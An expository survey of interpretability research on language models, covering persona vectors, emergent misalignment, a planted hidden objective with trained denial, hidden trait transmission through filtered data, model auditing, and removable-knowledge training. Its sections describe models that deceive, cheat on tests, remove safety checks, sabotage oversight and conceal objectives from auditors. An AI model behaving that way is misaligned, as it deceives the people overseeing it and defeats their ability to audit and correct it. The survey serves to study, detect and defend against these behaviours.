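The capacity of the supposed workspace is hard to measure because a J-lens direction is not the same as an idea. About 25 directions are typically active at once. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read were present at any point, across all the workspace layers combined. When it read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared after the first few items, including words it had not yet reached. The researchers interpret this as one category represented by many words.

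The lens also has only single-token labels, so it shows "prompt injection" as two separate words, and a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. It finds little in the first third of the network, which may be a limitation of the method. "Workspace" is therefore best read as a hypothesis about what these directions do, and the evidence that they influence the model's answers doesn't depend on that hypothesis.

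### Plans and the meaning of the text

Researchers can change a plan without changing everything the model has taken from the text. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku still wrote about hunger, so it had kept the subject of the first line. None of these experiments changed the model's representation of that subject while keeping the planned word.

But the plans don't seem to have features of their own. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues injected is also active when "green" appears in a text, even if misspelt. After they injected "rabbit", one of the model's lines ended in "a timid hare", so the feature apparently carried the word's meaning as well as its form. J-lens readings also mix what the model has read with what it might say. After the model read "shark" at the start of a list, the readings included "whale" and "ocean", although neither word had appeared.

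A feature such as "green" works as a plan because of where it is active and how the model uses it at later tokens. The parts of the model that use the plan also differ between tasks. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried most of the rhyme's influence in the four couplets they examined, but these heads contributed little when the model answered questions. It is therefore realistic to aim to change a particular plan, but not to remove "the planning part" of a model.

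The J-lens can sometimes distinguish an option a model is choosing from one that the prompt only mentions. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that its last choice had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. The prompt mentioned both options, but only the appropriate one appeared strongly in the lens, and swapping the two sets of directions reversed the model's decision. A researcher would need similar evidence to know whether a feature like "rabbit" meant that the model was planning to write the word or had only read about rabbits.

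## Character traits and hidden objectives

A character trait, such as a tendency to flatter, can affect everything a model writes, whereas a plan for a rhyme lasts only until the end of a line. An objective acquired in training could shape the model's behavior without the model ever stating it. Researchers look for traits and objectives much as they looked for the "rabbit" features, by finding a direction and testing what it does, but it is harder to tell what such a direction represents.

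### Three kinds of deception

Suppose a probe detects "deception" in a model's representations. It may have found an intention that the text describes, a trait that the model is displaying, or an objective that training gave it. These can come apart:

| Situation | Deception in the text | Deceptive reply | Training favoured deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| an ordinary model accurately summarises a fraud trial | yes | no | no |
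| an ordinary model lies because its instructions tell it to | yes | yes | no |
| a model trained to hide faults lies to a buyer | no | yes | yes |
| the same model translates a weather report | no | no | yes |

A probe trained to distinguish lies told under instruction from ordinary honest replies could learn to detect either the instruction or the lie. Running it on the summary of the trial would expose some of this confusion, because a probe for lying should give a low reading there. A stricter control is to give the model the same prompt many times and compare the deceptive replies with the others.

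To find an objective, the researcher instead has to run the same text through the model's versions from before and after the training in question and compare them. Even this may fail on the weather report, since an objective stored in the weights need not affect the activations when it is irrelevant to the task.

Many probes for "intent" detect only the intent expressed in the text. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, trained a small classifier to label prompts as benign, harmful or adversarial, with 96.7% accuracy. Used as a filter, it cut harmful responses by more than half compared with a filter based on the words themselves. But it detects the user's intention, not the model's, and would do so equally well in a model that always refused.

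Such a classifier might also rely on a few telltale words. Saglam and colleagues tested for this in a related experiment on scientific abstracts by masking the rarer words. Most pairs of fields remained easy to tell apart until they had masked more than half of the vocabulary, but computer science and electrical engineering became inseparable after 10%. Researchers can use masking to test whether a probe depends on vocabulary, but not whether it detects anything about the model's own conduct.

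### Persona vectors

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), evil and hallucination. The method starts with two opposed instructions, for example to flatter the user and to be frank. The model answers a set of questions under each, and another model scores the answers for the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the vector at layer $\ell$ as

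$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

where $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the answers with and without the trait, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream averaged over the tokens of answer $x$. A researcher can steer a model by adding or subtracting a multiple of $v_\ell$ at every token, or monitor it by computing $h \cdot v / |v|$, the length of its representation along the vector. Researchers also use the vectors to watch for changes in character during fine-tuning and to filter training data that would cause them.

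The two sets of answers differ in their instructions as well as in the trait. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for the presence of an instruction to flatter and one for flattery in the answer. If the two sets average (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.2), the difference vector is (1, 0.6). A frank answer given despite the instruction, at (1, 0), has a projection of 0.86 onto this vector, while spontaneous flattery, at (0, 1), has only 0.51. A monitor based on this vector would therefore flag the frank answer instead of the flattering one.

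Steering would not reveal the mistake, because adding (1, 0.6) will still make the model produce flattery if only the second number affects what it writes. Comparing flattering and frank answers to the same instruction would cancel the first number and leave a cleaner vector. The worry is realistic, because Saglam and colleagues found that adding one sentence telling the model to think step by step was enough to make the representations of otherwise identical questions linearly separable.

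The trait definitions also combine behavior with motive, which makes the vectors harder to interpret. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines hallucination as inventing details "in order to appear more knowledgeable", and its definition of evil includes malice and hatred. The judge is given only the answer, so it can score the invented details but can only infer the motive. A vector built from its scores therefore represents a way of answering, which is less than the trait's name suggests.

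### From a villain in a story to the assistant

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) mainly studied when persona vectors form, but they came close to testing whether described and displayed traits share a direction. They used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The early copies don't follow instructions, so the researchers gave them descriptions of a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and had them continue a story in which, for instance, Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. The vector for evil therefore came from text about a character's intentions rather than the model's own.

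Adding that vector to the finished chat assistant made its own answers more evil. Vectors for sycophancy, rudeness and humour also transferred, to different degrees. The model evidently uses some of the same directions to write about a malicious character and to behave like one, much as the "green" feature served both for reading the word and for planning to write it. Researchers therefore need to look at the text as well to tell which of the two a high reading reflects.

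The vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Later training to make the assistant harmless reduced how strongly the model expressed evil but didn't remove the evil vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the personas and later training adjusts their strength. Their results for four traits fit this conclusion but don't show that every trait of a finished assistant originates that early.

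The earliest vectors still worked, although their cosine with the final ones was only about 0.3. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify a direction very precisely. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports something similar for sycophancy. Vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, reduced it 68% as much as a purpose-made vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, despite pointing in quite different directions. As the paper notes, different directions don't prove different mechanisms, because both could affect the same later computation.

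### Traits without a dial

Zeng and colleagues tried the method on 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10. It was intractable if it started low and stayed there, or if the researchers could not extract a usable vector. Of 19 general traits, such as optimism and sarcasm, 16 were steerable in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models.

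The researchers infer that goal-directed behavior is part of the models' default mode and not a separate dimension. Their test can't establish this because they only added the vectors, and a trait that starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points. Even a direction that controls the trait would appear to have little effect. A fairer test would be to subtract a vector and check whether the model becomes less goal-directed while keeping its other abilities.

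Their experiments with pairs of vectors give better evidence about structure. When they added two vectors at once in Qwen, some pairs of steerable traits weakened each other, so that both appeared less strongly than they did alone. Traits are therefore not independent, at least at the high steering strength used here.

Researchers couldn't extract a vector for evil from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples the method required. A vector taken from a fine-tuned copy worked on the original model, though some refusals remained in its written reasoning. The initial failure was therefore not evidence that the model lacked a direction for evil.

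### The price in knowledge

If character and knowledge were fully separable, one could reduce a model's tendency to hallucinate without changing what it knows. *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, a post about further work with persona vectors, tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each in 20 different conversations. The training also made the model more likely to hallucinate on other questions, perhaps because new facts, like hallucinations, are claims the model previously had no grounds to make.

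The researchers tried two remedies. One subtracts the hallucination vector whenever the fine-tuned model answers. The other, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector is already present during training, the weights don't have to change in that direction to fit the data. At the strengths compared here, both remedies brought hallucination back to its original level.

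| Version of the model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
| fine-tuned, steered when answering | 37% |
| fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% |

Steering at answer time also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while preventative steering barely changed it. So the trait and the knowledge are partly separable, to a degree that depends on when one intervenes. The facts may still have been in the model despite the drop to 37%. Steering a model away from uncertain statements might stop it from stating a fact that it could still recognise, and the experiment did not test recognition.

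### A narrow lesson and a broad change

Emergent misalignment is an unintended change in a model's character, unlike the traits that researchers name in advance to find persona vectors. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, without any comment on the flaws. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 50%.

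In the most informative control, the insecure code stayed the same but the user asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Training on this data did not produce similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues propose that the misalignment depends on the intent the training data imply. A helpful assistant would write insecure code for a class, but giving it to an unsuspecting user without disclosing the flaw implies malice.

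They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and tested it every ten steps to see whether training could stop after the model learned the task but before its character changed. Models trained on insecure code began to differ from those trained on secure code in their coding before step 40, and in their broader answers at around step 40. Both differences then kept growing, so there was no good point to stop training.

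One explanation, defended in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that the fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier training to be harmless. A result from Betley and colleagues suggests that this explanation is incomplete. They found that a base model, which had never had such training, also gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. The comparison is imperfect because the base model answered everything with code. The researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, where it can be hard to tell a malicious answer from an insecure program.

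### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the change inside GPT-4o. They first showed that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer and used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, a procedure called model diffing.

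The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that can reveal misalignment and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of about 1,000 of the highest-ranked features and kept those that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then checked that subtracting these features from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. Finally, they read the passages that activated each feature most.

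Wang and colleagues call the feature with the strongest effect the toxic persona. It was most active on speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to adopt an unrestricted persona. Several of the other nine strongest features concern sarcasm or satire. According to the researchers, pretraining teaches a model many characters, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model's behavior changes well beyond the subject of the training.

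Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that could have given rise to these features and found stories about villains and domination. This supports the link between the characters in a model's training text and the model's behavior. Fine-tuning also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, so the erosion account may be partly right too.

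In the OpenAI study, the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, though this is slightly weaker evidence because the researchers had ranked the features using some of the same models. The feature was also substantially more active in models trained on data that was only 5% bad, although misalignment appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues think the feature might therefore give early warning of misalignment. But a model trained on 5% bad data is not an earlier stage of one trained on 75%, and it might never misbehave. The higher activity would then be a false alarm, or a sign of something their 44 prompts don't test.

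A reward-hacking experiment favours the second possibility. The researchers trained GPT-4o to cheat on the tests that check its programs. It scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts, yet the toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained not to cheat. The cheating model was also more deceptive in other tests. For example, it claimed to have answers that required tools it didn't have, and it was more willing to remove safety checks.

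### Whether values separate from skills

Several of these results suggest that a model's values and skills can change independently. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without making it malicious. Steering a model with the toxic persona feature made it malicious without training it on insecure code. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on about 140 examples of correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%. The resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code, so the broad misalignment was easier to undo than the habit of writing insecure code that had caused it.

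This resembles a double dissociation, but the measurements are incomplete. The skill tested was a habit of writing flawed code, which is a poor measure of ability, and the steering experiments checked only that the answers stayed coherent. A model with an altered character might also have lost some mathematical ability or medical knowledge. The experiment with new facts shows that such losses can be large.

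The values also do not form a single part. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas a feature for satire did cause factual errors. In the model that had learned to cheat, a feature for deception was among the best at making the model claim impossible answers, and a separate feature for descriptions of crimes was the best at making it sabotage oversight. Different training data also activated different mixtures of features. "Misaligned" seems to describe several related characters, and deleting the direction for one would leave the others.

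### A planted objective

A change of character like this shows in a model's answers. A concealed objective is harder to study, because researchers need a case where they know the objective. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created such a case for an "auditing game", in which four teams investigated a model without being told its objective.

The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training. The model's makers first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense. They then trained the model to act on most of these biases and to deny doing so.

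Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B, using a simpler training method based on pairs of better and worse answers. They left five biases out of that stage. The model exploited these five too, although they appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned more than a list of habits. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalise in this way, so two models can behave similarly on the trained biases but have learned different things.

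The result is good evidence that the model learned something more general than habits, but it doesn't quite prove that the model has an objective. A model that had learned to act out whatever those documents describe would produce the same result. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a situation where scoring well with the reward model and following the documents require different answers.

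### What the internals added

According to Wang and colleagues, some teams in the original game used sparse autoencoders to identify the unknown behaviour and trace it to the training data. They learned what to look for from the internal features, then confirmed it in the data. An auditor who could search the training documents for "reward model" would have found the answer quickly, but would first have had to know to search for that phrase.

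Training data won't always reveal the traits it teaches. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 that generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. An auditor could not have detected the problem by reading those sequences, but might have detected it by comparing the second model's internal features before and after training.

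Sheshadri and colleagues tried several ways to get their replica to reveal its biases. After being trained to hide them, the replica almost never admitted to them, even when the questioner knew about them. It also did not reveal them when they had it write the user's side of a conversation or complete a third-person account of the assistant's strange behaviour. The third-person method had revealed the biases in 11.4% of samples from the original model.

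They then applied an existing sparse autoencoder, trained on the ordinary Llama model, and examined the 20 features that were most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One of these features was also active at the words where the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film, adding a needless decimal place or urging the user to vote, and on the training documents that describe the biases. A shared feature across such different habits suggests a common cause, which could not be identified from any single answer.

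In the ordinary model, however, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, including machine learning. An auditor who didn't know the objective might have labelled it "technical content" and not investigated further. The researchers are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team in the game. They also don't report removing it to see whether the model stopped exploiting the biases, so it may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

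Outputs alone can reveal more than the failed interrogations did. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to each token before and after fine-tuning. In a model with the 52 biases, the method picked out "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language featured in one of the biases). It also picked out "AI", which points to the theme that connects the biases. The method needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, but no features or probes.

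Sheshadri and colleagues say that methods from the auditing game have since informed audits of production models. Such audits lack most of the advantages of these experiments. Wang and colleagues note that they already knew the bad behaviour, could elicit and grade it easily, and compared two versions of a model separated by a short fine-tuning run. Longer and more varied training changes many features at once, and most of those changes will have nothing to do with a hidden objective.

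*AuditBench* (2026) makes a broader comparison, in which an AI agent investigates 56 models with various planted behaviours. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that use other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools worked well by themselves but helped the agent little, so part of the difficulty may be in interpreting their output. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. The model in the auditing game learned its biases from synthetic documents, so an objective learned only from demonstrations would probably be harder to find.

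## Training models so that knowledge sits in a removable part

Ordinary training does not require a model to store its knowledge in separate places, so someone who looks for a separation afterwards may not find one. Developers who train a model themselves can try to create one. They choose some weights to hold a topic, restrict which weights each piece of text can update, and delete the chosen weights after training.

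The main alternative is data filtering, which removes text on the topic before training. But filters miss some of the relevant text, and a developer who wants one version with the knowledge and one without it has to train two models.

### Controlling what each text can change

During training, the error on each token produces a gradient for every weight, which determines how far that weight moves. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to block some of these gradients for chosen text. If $h$ is the output of one part of the network, they replace it with

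$$m\,h + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(h)$$

where $\text{stop}(h)$ has the same value as $h$ but lets no gradient through. The sum always equals $h$, so the prediction doesn't change. The gradient shrinks to $m$ times its usual size, and setting $m$ to 0 blocks it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers. Whenever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 through every coordinate of the residual stream except one. After training, the token most closely aligned with that coordinate was "California", as intended. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ranked near the top, although the researchers had not blocked gradients for those words. Adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California.

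Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". To see how it could happen, suppose some removable units have already specialised in biology, and the model is trained on an unlabelled biology article. A removable unit has an activation of 2 and an ordinary unit has an activation of 0.5. The gradient of each unit's outgoing weight is proportional to its activation, so the removable unit's weight changes four times as much. The effect of that change on the output is also proportional to the activation, so it is 16 times as large for the removable unit, which accounts for 16/17 of the improvement, or about 94%. Deleting that unit would remove most of what the model learned from the article.

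Absorption may give routing an advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete. To test this, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. They added new neurons, routed selected words from these stories to them, deleted the neurons, and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories. When only some of the stories were labelled, this worked better than filtering out the labelled ones. However, a reader in the online discussion of *Gradient Routing* questioned how to interpret the results, because deleting the neurons greatly raised the loss on both kinds of story before the fine-tuning. The rest of the model had evidently come to depend on the added neurons.

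### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed the method to address this dependence. In every layer, it set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 feed-forward units as removable weights. The table shows how training treats these weights when the topic to be removed is biology.

| Training text | Removable weights during prediction | Weights that change |
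|---|---|---|
| labelled as biology | active | removable weights only |
| labelled as another topic | set to zero | all other weights |
| unlabelled | active | all weights |

Setting the removable weights to zero while the model trains on other topics prevents the rest of the model from relying on them. Suppose the right word in a history article needs a score of 1, and the removable weights contribute 0.3. Ordinary training would stop once the other weights contributed 0.7, and deleting the removable weights would then lower the score to 0.7. If the removable weights are zero while the model trains on the article, the other weights have to learn to contribute the full 1.

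The 2024 method blocked gradients as they passed through a layer's outputs, which also disturbed the gradients of earlier weights. Selective gradient masking computes all the gradients for a training text normally, then discards those for weights that the text is not allowed to change. After training, the developer permanently sets the removable weights to zero.

The first test removed Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The researchers left some Spanish stories unlabelled to imitate an imperfect classifier. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the model after deletion predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights. Filtering the training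 data has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

This made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

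### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. An existing classifier assigned each article one topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters, a weak one that removed only the biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on each kind of article. High numbers are good for biology but bad for other topics.

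| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The negative values mean that filtering improved the model on general topics, because training time that would have gone to biology went to those topics instead. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept much more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology and did less damage elsewhere, so the case for masking depends on how much harm the last few per cent of biology knowledge could do.

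The removable weights also stored biology poorly. Even before they were deleted, the model's loss on biology was one that an ordinary model would reach with 85% less computing power. Much of the apparent removal was therefore a failure to learn biology in the first place. In another version of the experiment, the researchers set aside more units and let biology text also change the embeddings and the second feed-forward matrix. This reduced the shortfall, in compute terms, to 30% before deletion, and it rose to 88% afterwards. That rise is better evidence that the deleted weights held the knowledge, and the design is better for anyone who wants a model with biology as well as one without it.

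### Relearning as a test of removal

A model can do badly on a topic because it lacks the knowledge or because something blocks access to it. Researchers distinguish the two by fine-tuning the model on the topic and measuring how quickly its performance recovers. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a little training may be enough to restore access. Researchers compare this speed with that of a model trained on data with the topic filtered out, which has to learn most of the material from scratch.

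Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other text until the models matched the ordinary model's loss on biology. They also included a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to push its representations of the unwanted text in a random direction.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
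| weak filter | 85 million |
| gradient masking | 92 million |
| strict filter | 92 million |

RMU had mostly suppressed the knowledge, whereas the masked model had to relearn about as much as a filtered one. A generally weaker model might also relearn slowly, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training that had the same loss on general topics as the masked model. In this comparison, the masked model recovered in about the same number of steps as the weakly filtered one, though it improved faster at first. The researchers suggest that masking had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

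These models were too small to test for dangerous knowledge, so all the results are based on how well the models predict text. Deletion also doesn't protect against someone who supplies the missing information in the prompt.

### Several removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied the idea to larger models and several topics at once. They added four small feed-forward modules to every layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When they trained models with 800 million parameters, virology text always updated the virology module and updated the shared weights half the time. General text updated the shared weights, with one random module also active a fifth of the time so that the shared weights would work with or without it. A company could then turn on the virology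 module only for approved users.

The result closely matched five separately filtered models and took a fifth as much training. Turning on several modules together did not reduce performance, even though the model had never trained with all of them active. LoRA adapters, trained one subject at a time on top of a frozen model, matched the modules when used alone but interfered with each other when combined.

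The modules' clearest advantage came when half the training text had no labels. After removal, the model predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Part of that remaining performance comes from general command of language rather than knowledge of the subjects, since a model without any knowledge of virology can still predict many of the words in a virology paper. Roland and colleagues think this is why the gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed subjects widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

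The relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than the 92 million that the masked Wikipedia model needed to recover. The model did not easily relearn the removed subjects, but a determined attacker could train it for much longer.

### Passages instead of topics

A passage that a model has memorised word for word is harder to confine than a topic, because it may be written in the same language and style as the rest of the training text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a model on 20,000 children's stories and made it memorise another 100 by repeating each one 128 times. They then tried two methods of finding and removing the neurons responsible. When the repeated text included strings of random tokens, one method could remove it with little damage. Ordinary stories were much harder to remove without harming the model's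 general ability. This fits the finding of Du and colleagues that memorised answers build on the general computation.

Ghosal and colleagues then tried to force the separation during training by letting repeated stories change only a set of memory neurons and other stories change only the general neurons. The model became worse at predicting new stories even with all its neurons in place, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, which were also good examples of English. Deleting the memory neurons made the predictions even worse, and this damage grew with further training. The memory neurons had stayed active on every story, so the general neurons had adapted to them, as in the example with the scores of 0.3 and 0.7.

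Their solution was to divide the feed-forward units into general neurons (70%), which every story changes, and sinks (30%). Each story has an identifier that switches on the same third or so of the sinks whenever the story appears. The general neurons learn what the stories have in common, because every story reinforces it. They also learn details of a repeated story, but the many other stories that the model trains on before the next repetition tend to overwrite these. A sink is inactive for most of those other stories, so it keeps the details better. Once the sinks can predict the story, there is less error left for the general neurons to correct. Because the selection of sinks changes from story to story, the general neurons can't come to depend on any particular sink.

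After the researchers deleted the sinks, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, whereas the ordinary model's loss on those stories was close to zero. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between loss on repeated stories and loss on new ones.

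The sinks therefore held much of the memorised text, but the general neurons still held some. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could extract this remaining text. The method also depends on recognising repeated passages. It tolerated wrong identifiers on 10% of the repetitions but worked much less well when 50% were wrong.

The failure of forced separation here is compatible with the biology results. Selective gradient masking switches off the removable weights while the model trains on text labelled as being about other topics, and Ghosal and colleagues' forced version did not do this. What a model learns from one children's story also helps more with other stories than what it learns from biology articles helps with other topics.

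### Moving knowledge into new experts

All these methods have to be used from the start of training, so they can't be applied to an existing model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge within three finished mixture-of-experts models of roughly 26 to 35 billion parameters. In these models, each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

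REX adds eight experts to every layer. Each copies an existing expert that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text. The researchers weaken the originals and continue training. During this training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, general text changes only the old ones, and extra terms in the loss train the router to send each kind of text to the matching experts. The researchers then delete the new experts and apply RMU to the remaining model.

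The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Guessing would give 25%. The fine-tuning in the last three rows used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without the life-science material.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| new experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
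| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| experts deleted, RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| fine-tuned with experts attached, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Most of the knowledge remained after the new experts were removed. The models kept 65%, 67% and 84% of their original above-chance accuracy. The new experts also held the knowledge, since adding them back to the Qwen model after RMU raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. REX therefore put a working copy of the knowledge in the new experts but only partly erased it from the old weights, and RMU had to suppress the rest.

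Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, the version they would release. It shows that a developer can fine-tune the complete model and then delete the experts without bringing back most of the hazardous knowledge. But anyone who downloads the released model has to fine-tune it without those experts. The row above is closer to that situation, and there accuracy roughly doubled in two of the three models, even though the training text had nothing to do with biology. That is still better than RMU alone, after which accuracy returned almost to its original level in two of the models. Fine-tuning on biology would probably recover more.

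### A separate store for facts

Developers can also store facts outside the ordinary weights. In a limited-memory language model, a design from 2025, software moves facts such as birthplaces from the training text into a database. The model learns to query the database and continue from the answer. The loss excludes the answer, so training doesn't reward the model for memorising it. Developers can correct such a fact by changing one database entry, which is much simpler than editing weights after training.

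The lookup memory that DeepSeek introduced in 2026 stores learned vectors instead of readable facts. The model retrieves vectors for short sequences of tokens, such as a name, and adds the result to its residual stream. The early feed-forward layers might then need to add less information about a subject.

Neither design guarantees that the rest of the model contains only reasoning. A limited-memory model can still memorise facts that the software failed to mark. DeepSeek's vectors can hold whatever helps to predict the next token, including common phrases and grammar. The other weights are trained alongside these vectors, so they may depend on them. Reasoning also has to suit the way facts are stored. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model that relies on a database needs to look up the state, determine that it needs another fact, and look up the capital.

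### Sparse networks

Another approach makes the whole network easier to take apart without deciding where each topic should go. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most of the weights are zero. With fewer connections to follow, the circuits for particular tasks are small enough for a person to inspect. However, a sparse network can compute less than an ordinary network of the same size.

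In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Their model, trained on children's stories, has five layers with 8,192 feed-forward neurons each. Only the eight most active neurons in a layer can affect its output for any token. A language model's descriptions of the neurons predicted their activity with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The neurons they examined included one for planning verbs and one for loud noises.

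The circuits were also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons reproduced 95% of that probability with all the other feed-forward neurons switched off. For 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach this level, and the median was 12. Removing the eleven neurons from the full model still left "eat" with 20% of its original probability, so other neurons could partly replace them. The counts also leave out attention, which may contribute a good deal to the predictions.

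To estimate the price, they trained 35 models and fitted the loss as

$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where $K$ is the number of active neurons per layer and $M$ is the width of the layer relative to the residual stream. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. Compared with an ordinary model, the price is higher. The ordinary model with the same loss had only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many.

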